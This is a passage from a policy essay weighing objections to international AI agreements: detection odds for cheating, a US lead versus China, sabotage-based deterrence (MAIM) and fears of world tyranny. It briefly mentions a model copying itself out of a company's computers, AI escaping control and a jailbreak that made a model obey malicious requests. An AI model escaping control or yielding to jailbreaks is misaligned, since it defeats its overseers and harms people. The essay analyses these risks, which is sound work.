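A country could also violate the agreement openly. It could expel the inspectors and start training on chips that everybody knew about, much as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before testing a bomb. *Plan A*, a list of further research for the *AI 2040* scenario, includes an objection by Tom Davidson, who compares the restricted computing power to "dry tinder" that developers could quickly redirect if the agreement collapsed. In the scenario, each side keeps its newest computers where the other can reach them, so a country that broke the deal would risk losing them. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* discusses a more drastic option, dismantling the chips and the factories, which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose to keep the chips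 so that people could go on using existing AI, and it accepts that a violator would need less time as a result.

### Countries that stay out

Some countries may never join. Companies there could avoid the cost of complying and undercut competitors in member states, who would then press their own governments to leave. A coalition led by the United States and China would have strong influence over most countries through access to chips and the threat of sanctions, but much less over a holdout that can supply itself.

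A reader of the reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised the harder case of drug cartels, which are rich, difficult to defeat and interested in new weapons, and might hire AI researchers who had lost their jobs. MIRI answered that governments would treat this much as they treat the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, by cracking down on smuggled chips and discouraging recruits. It added that existing chips would still have legal uses, so the world would not be full of unwanted ones. This answer is reasonable while training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a team of rare experts, but it becomes less so as training methods improve.

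### How much certainty is enough?

No method will catch every cheat, but an agreement may not need one that does. Suppose a country gains *G* from cheating if nobody finds out in time, and loses *L* if somebody does. Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection is at least

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a violator would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain by going undetected, a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the loss and gain are equal, it takes 50%, and if the gain is ten times the loss, 91%. An agreement can therefore work with rough checks when cheating would gain little, but it needs near-certain detection when cheating could bring a permanent advantage. Current methods can't detect a well-hidden site of a few thousand chips that reliably.

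Detection also has to come early enough. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project, they have a 72% chance of finding it within a year but only a 27% chance within three months. Faster progress in AI would give inspectors less time, which would lower their chance of finding the project in time even if they were just as good.

The gain from cheating depends on what everyone else is doing. If an agreement lets companies continue under shared limits, a secret project with 100,000 chips has to compete, without customers or open recruitment, against legal projects that have far more. Under a halt, the same project might take the lead because its rivals have stopped. A halt therefore needs the most reliable checks, even though its central rule is the simplest. The comparison with legal projects matters less if the fear is losing control of an AI rather than losing the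 lead, since even a project that came second could build an AI that escaped.

As in the two-state game, a country that thinks its own AI is dangerous enough has reason to hold back even if nobody is watching. But it might still go slightly past an agreed limit if it believed a small step was safe. A small violation would bring a smaller advantage, so a moderate chance of detection might be enough to deter it, unless many small steps added up to a large one.

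## The objection that one country or alliance should stay ahead instead

If a government can't be sure of detecting violations of an AI agreement, it might prefer to stay ahead of its rivals rather than rely on their promises. Supporters of this strategy argue that a lead held by a democracy would give its developers time to make AI safe. The leader could also set the terms on which other countries use AI, and would be less vulnerable if they broke their promises.

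*Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an influential early statement of this objection. According to Kannegieter (2024), who thought its assumptions needed more scrutiny, the essay predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and said "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a large enough lead that it could use some of it for safety at the most dangerous moment. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once China could see that it would lose.

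In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies, developing an idea he first put forward in 2024. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Each would keep authority over its own affairs. Countries that met the coalition's standards could join later, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His coalition is a form of global coordination, but unlike MIRI's halt, which starts with the United States and China, it would exclude China at first.

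The American government also treats AI as a contest. The title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins *Winning the Race*. The plan aims at "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack" (quoted in Anthropic's *2028*, 2026), so that other countries build on American chips and models. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above both safety and job losses (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

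The strategy makes AI safer only if the lead is large enough and the leader uses it to work on safety. Rivals must also tolerate being behind, and something must restrain the leader.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap may have narrowed in 2026. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a four-month estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The estimate covers only models that anyone can download, so the true gap would be smaller if a Chinese company had a better unreleased model, and larger if an American company did.

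Some estimates give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put it at around 3% in October. Even a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models from any country were eight points behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Eight points is only about 5% of the score of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, but it corresponds to four months of progress.

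Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could extend their lead over China to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It cites an analysis that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It argues that Chinese companies have stayed close partly by using American technology. Smugglers bring in banned chips, and in one case prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Companies also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the export rules did not cover in May. Some train their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation, and open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

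Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from tighter controls. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, yet its lead has averaged only seven months. A two-year lead would therefore require much better enforcement, or a chip shortage that slows China much more than it has so far.

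The size of today's lead also doesn't show how long the United States could pause without losing it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, say the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China's progress comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from American technology. If American companies stopped and China continued at a fraction *h* of its previous speed, a lead of *g* months would last *g*/*h* months.

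| American lead | China continues at full speed | At half speed | At a quarter of its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 72 months |

A pause would not automatically slow China, because its companies could keep learning from existing American models until their own were as good. The United States would also have to stop distillation and smuggling. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

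Today's lead might be long enough to finish a set of safety tests or fix a known fault. But even the longest pause in the table is far too short if making superintelligence safe takes decades, as MIRI's researchers think it could.

### Would the leader slow down?

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, basically nothing would stop them both from pushing ahead. Anthropic adds that close competition would make governments reluctant to regulate. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful.

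A country or alliance that is ahead can take time for safety without losing its lead, but it still has to choose to do so. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent's ranking of the risks suggests the same priority. A government that sees the lead as the goal is unlikely to give up part of it for safety, however large the lead becomes.

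American companies also race one another. A company that paused alone would lose its lead over its American rivals, even though the country would stay ahead of China. The United States would therefore need domestic rules to turn a national lead into time for safety work. Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. But in Gan's model of the race, testing alone wouldn't slow companies down, so they would probably also need a common limit on development speed.

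Supporters can reply that a Chinese lead would be worse for safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, according to Anthropic. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they are much weaker evidence about whether either country could control a superintelligence.

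### Would rivals wait?

A government that expected a rival to gain permanent power over it might attack before that happened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this danger, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplies data for training AI.

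Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would provoke them to sabotage its project. The clearest trigger would be a project that had begun recursive self-improvement. Its rivals would have reason to fear that success could put them at that state's mercy and that failure could release an AI nobody controlled.

Sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying on the project, and might then use hackers or insiders to quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them or their power stations.

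Hendrycks and colleagues think this could be stable because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. A state that expected to lose its data centres would gain little from rushing ahead. They also oppose a crash programme by the United States to build superintelligence first, because China would notice the enormous facilities and have a reason to attack them. To make a war less likely, states could tell one another in advance how they would respond, and build data centres far from cities. They could also inspect one another's projects or share an off-switch.

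In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and gives a personal estimate of the probability of each. The second and third estimates assume that the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence | 70% | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
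| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China might fear a war, or expect to catch up anyway |
| The United States backs down | 60% | It might think China was bluffing, or move its AI underground |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would hold back American AI. The result depends heavily on the estimates, and would be 51% if each were 80%.

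Detection is one of the main weaknesses. China's spies could probably learn what American companies were building, but working out what an unprecedented technology would do is much harder. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might recognise it too late. There is also no obvious threshold at which China should act, because the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event.

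Vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but Delaney argues that Russia would be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so. China could also begin with a small cyberattack, which would show the United States where the limits were while both sides still had time to negotiate.

This assumes that each side would read the other's signals correctly. Data centres are important to a country's economy and armed forces, so a strike that China meant as limited might look like the start of a larger war. The American government might also feel it could not be seen to give in.

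Responding to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a superpower would not stay passive while a rival gained an overwhelming advantage. They think it would be tempted to sabotage the rival whether or not anyone approved, and that the right measures could make this temptation less dangerous. This is a good argument for planning how to avoid a war, but it also counts against trying to keep a national lead, because rivals have more reason to attack when they expect the lead to be more decisive.

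A 2026 proposal would combine deterrence with cooperation. An international organisation would gather most of the world's leading chips at a few secure sites, where AI development would continue at an agreed pace. The organisation could cut off a dangerous project's computing power. Each member state could also intervene, using shared off-switches if possible and force only in extreme cases. France, Britain or other willing countries could start the organisation and announce in advance what would make them intervene.

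Inspectors would find it much easier to watch a few known sites than to search the world for chips, and no single authority would control the off-switches. The hard part would be getting the United States and China to put their best chips at those sites. A government that agreed to this would already have accepted most of what deep coordination requires. A smaller country that threatened to intervene before the two countries agreed might be ignored, or might start the conflict it wanted to prevent.

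### What would restrain the leader?

A lead large enough to deter every rival might also let the leader dominate its allies and its own citizens. Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

In June Amodei proposed laws to enforce this. Courts and legislatures would oversee fully autonomous weapons, and the government could not use such weapons domestically or buy people's data in bulk to get around privacy protections. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He also worries that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

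These laws would mostly protect people inside the leading country. Others could not vote its government out and might be unable to resist it. They would have to rely on its promises, even though the strategy would spare the leader from doing the same. Delaney considers whether the United States could promise China that it would not use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. Such a promise would be hard to make binding, because no one else could enforce it once the United States had a decisive advantage. One possible safeguard is to design American AI so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any new AI that lacks the same rule. But China would need a way to check this, and the United States might not want to restrict itself.

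### Does strength help negotiations?

Bessent said China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", as Seth reported. Anthropic also thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. The side that is ahead has more to offer, including chips and access to its models, and a rival that expects to lose a race has more reason to end it.

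A leading country can also pause first, briefly, without losing its lead. If the United States were seven months ahead and paused for two, it would still be about five months ahead if China didn't pause. If China did, both could extend the pause. Pausing first would be much riskier if the two countries were evenly matched.

Bessent's remark doesn't show that the American lead brought China to the talks. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said in May that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together for the common good. Each government described the talks in the way that suited it. Bessent's conclusion also makes a deeper agreement harder to reach, because it rules out any limit that would let China catch up.

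The nuclear record is mixed on whether a lead helps a country secure agreements. The American monopoly on the bomb did not win Soviet support for the Baruch Plan. The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests came when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but the first limits on long-range missiles came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

Modest cooperation on AI fits the national-lead strategy quite well. In November 2026, Bessent said the two countries would keep competing while exchanging methods for testing models and warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times. Neither measure requires the United States to give up its lead. Research on verification would also help both sides, since it would make a limit possible later without committing anyone to one now.

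Export controls are harder to reconcile with a deeper agreement. The United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections, but that would shrink the lead. Amodei would let countries have the chips if they meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. This is a reasonable condition for an alliance of democracies, but to meet it, China's government would have to change how it rules as well as how it develops AI. China would be more likely to accept an agreement limited to safety, because it would have to change less.

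## The objection that a worldwide authority would be dangerous or would govern badly

An authority able to stop both the United States and China from building dangerous AI would have more power than any international body has ever had. Some critics fear that it would become a tyranny nobody could remove. Others expect it to govern badly even with good intentions, because no single body knows enough to make good rules for the whole world. Both objections apply mainly to the deepest forms of coordination, though some critics think the shallower forms lead to the deeper ones.

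### Why a world tyranny might never end

The philosopher Immanuel Kant wanted states to end war by forming a federation. But he thought many separate states, even at risk of war with each other, were better than one power that absorbed the others. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he warned that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become "a soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

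Scholars disagree about why Kant warned against a world state. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only one created by force, and Arthur Ripstein reads the warning as a rejection of colonialism. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant knew most states had begun with violence and still believed they could reform. On Fang's reading, Kant thought reform would be harder in a world state. A king with rivals needs a prosperous country, so he has to leave his subjects enough freedom to trade, and that freedom helps them become politically enlightened. A world ruler would not face this pressure. World politics would also seem so remote to most people that they would lose interest in discussing it.

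The economist Bryan Caplan came to a similar conclusion from the history of totalitarian states. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005), he notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years, and that the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a totalitarian regime needs successors who believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so Caplan considers movement toward one the great political danger. He considers the great technological danger to be anything that helps a regime solve its succession problem. An AI that kept enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died would solve that problem.

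Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would be used to justify it, and suggested that "unification itself is the greater threat", as Econlib (2008) quotes him. That comparison depended on his low estimates of the other threats. Of the catastrophes discussed in the book containing his chapter, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction could accept Caplan's 5% and conclude that AI is the greater threat.

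The trade-off can be written down. Suppose a world authority lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *c* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *t*, and suppose a permanent tyranny would be *b* times as bad as the catastrophe. Considering only these two dangers, the authority is worth having if

*c* > *bt*.

If a worldwide authority cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, and tyranny were as bad as catastrophe, the authority would be worth having as long as it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 6 percentage points. If tyranny were half as bad, the limit would be 12 points. Nobody knows these numbers, but the example shows why people who agree about the danger of world government can still disagree about whether to risk it.

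One reader of Caplan's 2005 post doubted that a constitution could restrain a world government, since governments already disregard their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Another reader, Herb Kahler, replied that a planned, democratic world government would be less prone to dictatorship in one respect, because a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemies to justify extraordinary powers. But a ruler can also point to enemies at home, and an AI authority could always cite the danger of a secret project. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also stresses that people cannot "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere.

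*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the most general version of this objection. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. When an ordinary state governs badly, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and better-run countries give its reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom writes that "all the eggs are in one basket", and that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent. A good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping different societies within it.

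A singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. An agency that only inspects data centres isn't a singleton, because it has no control over taxes or territory and states could abolish it. But a project that alone possessed a superintelligence might become one, even if its treaty described it as a research organisation. The danger of tyranny therefore depends much more on who controls the most powerful AI than on how many countries sign an agreement.

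A permanent tyranny would be difficult to establish. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. A powerful world authority would make the first step easier, since a would-be dictator could take over an existing institution instead of conquering the world.

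### Fear as a route to world government

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, thinks fear of catastrophe could give rise to a world state. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he discussed two novels from the early 1900s in which the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world. Neither novel explains very well how he gains power. Thiel's explanation is that, now that weapons exist that could end civilisation, a ruler could gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". The resulting state would be "a power with no check". To stop people from programming dangerous AI, it would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere".

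In July 2026, Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay that applies this to worldwide treaties, harmonised regulations and AI moratoriums. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel and Wolfe think AI safety researchers are unwittingly building the institutions a future tyrant would need. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. He adds that the theory rules out debate, because nobody can discuss an AI rule in good faith with people they regard as servants of the Antichrist.

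Thiel's business interests don't make him wrong, and his political argument can be made without the theology. Frightened people accept government powers they would otherwise refuse. But since 1945, fear has done little to create a world state. Fear of the atomic bomb led to the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union blocked, and later to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which any member can leave with three months' notice. COVID-19 led to an agreement that explicitly denies the World Health Organization the power to order lockdowns. Fear has more often strengthened national governments, as it did in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

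Thiel does not want people to ignore the dangers of technology. The slogan "one world or none", the title of a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, makes a world state sound like the only way to survive. Thiel instead describes the choice as one between Antichrist and Armageddon, two bad options, which encourages people to look for a third. A narrow agreement on the most dangerous AI might be a third option, but Thiel doubts that it would keep power at lower levels, because once people treat a danger as absolute, they want the highest authority to deal with it.

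### From counting chips to watching people

Thiel goes straight from stopping dangerous AI to monitoring every keystroke. In between are several steps, and each needs something further to be true.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count AI chips and visit large data centres | Governments agree on a limit |
| Inspectors look for small groups of chips | Better training methods make small groups dangerous |
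| Inspectors question researchers and monitor their work | Governments decide that research must slow down too |
| Inspectors monitor ordinary computers | People could build or run a dangerous AI on them, and other defences are inadequate |
| Officials use the information against their critics | Courts, legislatures and other states fail to stop them |
| Nobody can remove the officials | States can no longer leave, withhold money or resist |

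Counting chips in large data centres reveals little about anyone's private life. But training methods are already improving quickly, and if that continues, the authority may have to monitor small groups of chips too. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 100 of these chips take about eight months to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after two years 11 chips could produce an equally good model in the same time. After five years, one chip could do it in about three months, and after ten years in about nine hours.

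An authority that still wanted to prevent that model after ten years would have to watch everyone who owned a good chip. A limit on computing power meant to last for decades therefore leads toward general surveillance, unless research slows down. To address this, MIRI would also restrict research, which moves its plan to the third row of the table immediately. A limit lasting two or three years would put much less pressure on governments to watch individuals.

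The case for monitoring ordinary computers also depends on other defences being inadequate. In a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reader points out that mass surveillance is only one way to counter a dangerous biological technology, and that very good vaccines or protective equipment would work too. Patched software could similarly protect against AI-assisted hacking. Extreme surveillance is easiest to justify as protection against an uncontrolled superintelligence, because nobody has a comparable defence against that.

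The last two steps are political and don't follow from the technology, although surveillance makes both easier. Inspectors could limit the danger by recording how much computing a site does and as little as possible about its purpose. But recording less makes it harder to tell whether a company is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

### How well safeguards would hold

Existing inspectorates are the best evidence that an international body can keep to a narrow job. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons since 1997, and neither has come close to ruling its members. Their usual problem has been weakness, as when Iraq hid its nuclear programme from inspectors. However, both inspect things that other people own. The Baruch Plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would have owned the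 uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, but states never tried this. The inspectorates' record is therefore reassuring about a body that checks data centres, but it is little evidence about a joint project that owns the world's most powerful AI.

Kant defined despotism as government in which whoever makes the laws also carries them out, since such a ruler can change the law to suit the case. MIRI wants its council to be able to change the agreement's terms quickly. If the same council also directed the inspectors, it would be despotic by Kant's definition. A separate assembly could set the limits, but it would probably be slower to update them.

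The main safeguard for a joint project is to divide control among its members. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each country would fear the others and demand checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, and it is especially unlikely that most of the leaders in a coalition would. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than 0.1%.

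That figure is too favourable to MacAskill's own project. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, and half of the data centres would be on its territory. Authoritarian movements also spread from one country to another, so the leaders' ambitions would not be independent of each other. MacAskill would add a rule against making the AI loyal to any one country or person. The rule is important because a dictator with obedient AI would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. But the members would partly have to trust that the rule was being followed, because nobody can yet confirm what a model's aims are.

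An expiry date helps if the members can enforce it. States can let an agreement lapse, as they did when New START ended on schedule in February 2026. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, but by the time its members negotiated permanent terms, the project might have a superintelligence, and whoever controlled it could refuse to give it up. An expiry date is a much better safeguard for an inspectorate, which wouldn't control anything as powerful, but governments would start preparing to race as the date approached.

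### Would the winner of a race be a likelier tyrant?

Supporters of a worldwide authority can reply that a tyrant might emerge sooner without one. Bostrom expects that a group with a decisive lead in AI could stop everyone else from catching up, and so become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the global level, without anyone's consent. States that created a singleton beforehand could share its benefits more fairly. MacAskill likewise wants an international project largely to prevent one country from controlling superintelligence.

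*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that people overrate drone armies and superhuman persuasion as routes to tyranny, compared with more mundane methods. Without any AI, Stalin and Mao became almost impossible to displace. A president or prime minister who already has great power could use AI to consolidate it faster, although opponents could also use AI to watch the government and organise against it.

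The reply is strong if the winner of a race would gain a decisive lead. So far, developers have caught up with one another within months. If that continues, a race may produce several rival powers rather than a world tyrant, and a world authority would be the greater danger. But if AI began to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months might be decisive. Anyone who expects this has good reason to fear both a national winner and a badly designed joint project.

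A halt would avoid both, because nobody would own a superintelligence, but a long halt would require the intrusive monitoring described above. An international authority also wouldn't prevent ordinary dictatorships. A government could use the AI it already has to suppress its own people while obeying every limit on training new models.

Some scholars think the world will unite in any case. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that several theories of international relations predict a world system of governance, which would reduce the risk of human extinction. Koenig-Archibugi's *The controversial case for a world government* contends that such a government need not bring tyranny. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not emerge eventually, since people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states. If they are right, designing a good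 world authority would be better than opposing every form of it. But the trend is less clear than it looks, because empires have broken up and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. There is also the worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to Rousseau, that evils committed on the way to a world government might outweigh its benefits.

### What a central authority would not know

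The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) why even a well-meaning central planner makes mistakes. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and the people who have it often cannot put it into a report. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to another metal, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. A planner would have to collect all their knowledge before giving each of them the right instructions.

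A world authority that decided how people could use AI would lack local knowledge. A nurse may know that a diagnostic program fails on the older scanners in one hospital, and a teacher may know which pupils use a tutoring program to avoid thinking. The authority's officials would learn of such things late, if at all. Voters would have trouble correcting the officials' mistakes because, as the Cato Institute argues, a world government would worsen the voter ignorance that already troubles national democracies.

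Hayek's argument is weaker against a limit on a few very dangerous projects. The price of a training run includes the cost of chips and electricity but not the risk to everyone else, so a developer can't judge from prices when to stop. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself wanted an international authority that could stop states from harming their neighbours but could not tell people what to do. A ban on unsupervised self-improving AI fits that description much better than an international project that plans the world's AI development.

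Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people govern shared resources without a private owner or a central ruler. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey who had fought over the best spots. After years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of fishing sites and drew lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one site east every day, and from January one site west, so everyone had a turn at the good sites. Cheating was easy to spot because the fisher whose turn it was would find another boat at the site.

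Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements of this kind, the users helped to make the rules and watched one another, and penalties began small. Larger systems were often built from smaller ones. In such a polycentric system, the best size for each centre depended on its task. In studies of American cities, Ostrom and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized police forces generally patrolled neighbourhoods better than large ones, while crime laboratories worked well on a larger scale.

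The fishers Ostrom studied had years for trial and error, since a bad season left most of the fish in the sea. An error with a superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn from it. The fishers could also see each other's boats, whereas AI developers work in secret. Ostrom's work is a strong argument for letting countries try different rules on schools, jobs and medicine, but a weaker one for letting them do so with dangers that could kill everyone.

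### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous training method. The world could have one regulator whose decision applies everywhere, or ten that judge independently, each for a tenth of the world.

| | One regulator | Ten regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the world with the wrong rule | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the whole world has the wrong rule | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
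| Chance that at least one place has the wrong rule | 10% | 65% |

If the method causes only local damage, ten regulators are better, because places that decide wrongly can learn from the others. If one wrong approval could release an AI that endangers everyone, a single regulator is much safer. Real regulators copy one another, so all ten are more likely to make the same mistake than the table shows, but it is also less likely that at least one of them will wrongly approve the method.

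OpenAI's proposal to base limits on perplexity shows how a shared mistake might happen. Kaplan fears that it would push companies toward a riskier way of training AI. If he is right, a worldwide limit would push every leading company that way at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. If only one country adopted the limit, others could see the results and choose a different measure.

### Defences that need no centre

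Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to reduce the need for a central authority by making the world harder to attack, without giving anyone the power to decide who counts as an attacker. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive or decentralised and "acc" for acceleration. People would speed up technologies that help them protect themselves, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and better ways of checking information.

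Buterin dislikes plans for a single AI project, including an international one. In nine polls, he asked his social media followers to choose between a ten-year delay to advanced AI and a monopoly on it, varying who would hold the monopoly. The majority preferred the delay each time. His followers are not typical of the public, but the result suggests that some opponents of centralised power would prefer a halt to MacAskill's project.

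Buterin has also admitted that defence might not be enough. In "d/acc: one year later" (2025), he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the bodies could not shut down one country and spare another. This partly answers the objection that whoever licenses chips could use the licences to dominate other countries. The bodies could still threaten to stop everyone, though the countries behind them would suffer too.

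Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar whose book Chesterman reviewed, thinks the world will probably not get a single system of AI rules. Institutions already have overlapping responsibilities and influence one another. Scholars call this regime complexity. Maas sees some advantages in it, since institutions can experiment and learn from each other, and a divided world can have rules that reflect its differences. Chesterman finds this a "very glass-half full analysis" and suggests that the main thing missing is a set of red lines on uncontrollable or uncontainable AI.

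Overlapping rules can also leave large gaps. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven rich countries were party to all of the seven most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred countries were party to none. Companies can move to places with the weakest rules. Maas hopes that small groups of like-minded countries will agree on norms that others later accept, but Chesterman replies that this takes time the rest of the world might not have.

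### Starting before everyone agrees

Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues for starting with whoever is willing. His 2026 paper, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, finds that leading companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together after one. Even very good prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous faults and 100 occur, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

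The company policies contain triggers, such as a rule that a model with a certain dangerous ability needs stronger safeguards before release. But they lack a plan for cases where the danger is unclear. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers and then fail to improve itself. The company, the cloud providers and several governments would have to decide what to do without knowing how dangerous the model was or how the others would react.

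Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, and companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would file plans for each. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the participant would do, and what money and staff it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, then test them in exercises. Participants might put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

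The registry is a good idea partly because the participants don't have to agree on how likely a disaster is. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players could prevent a catastrophe by contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed. The registry would make participants less uncertain about what the others would do, though they would still be uncertain about the danger.

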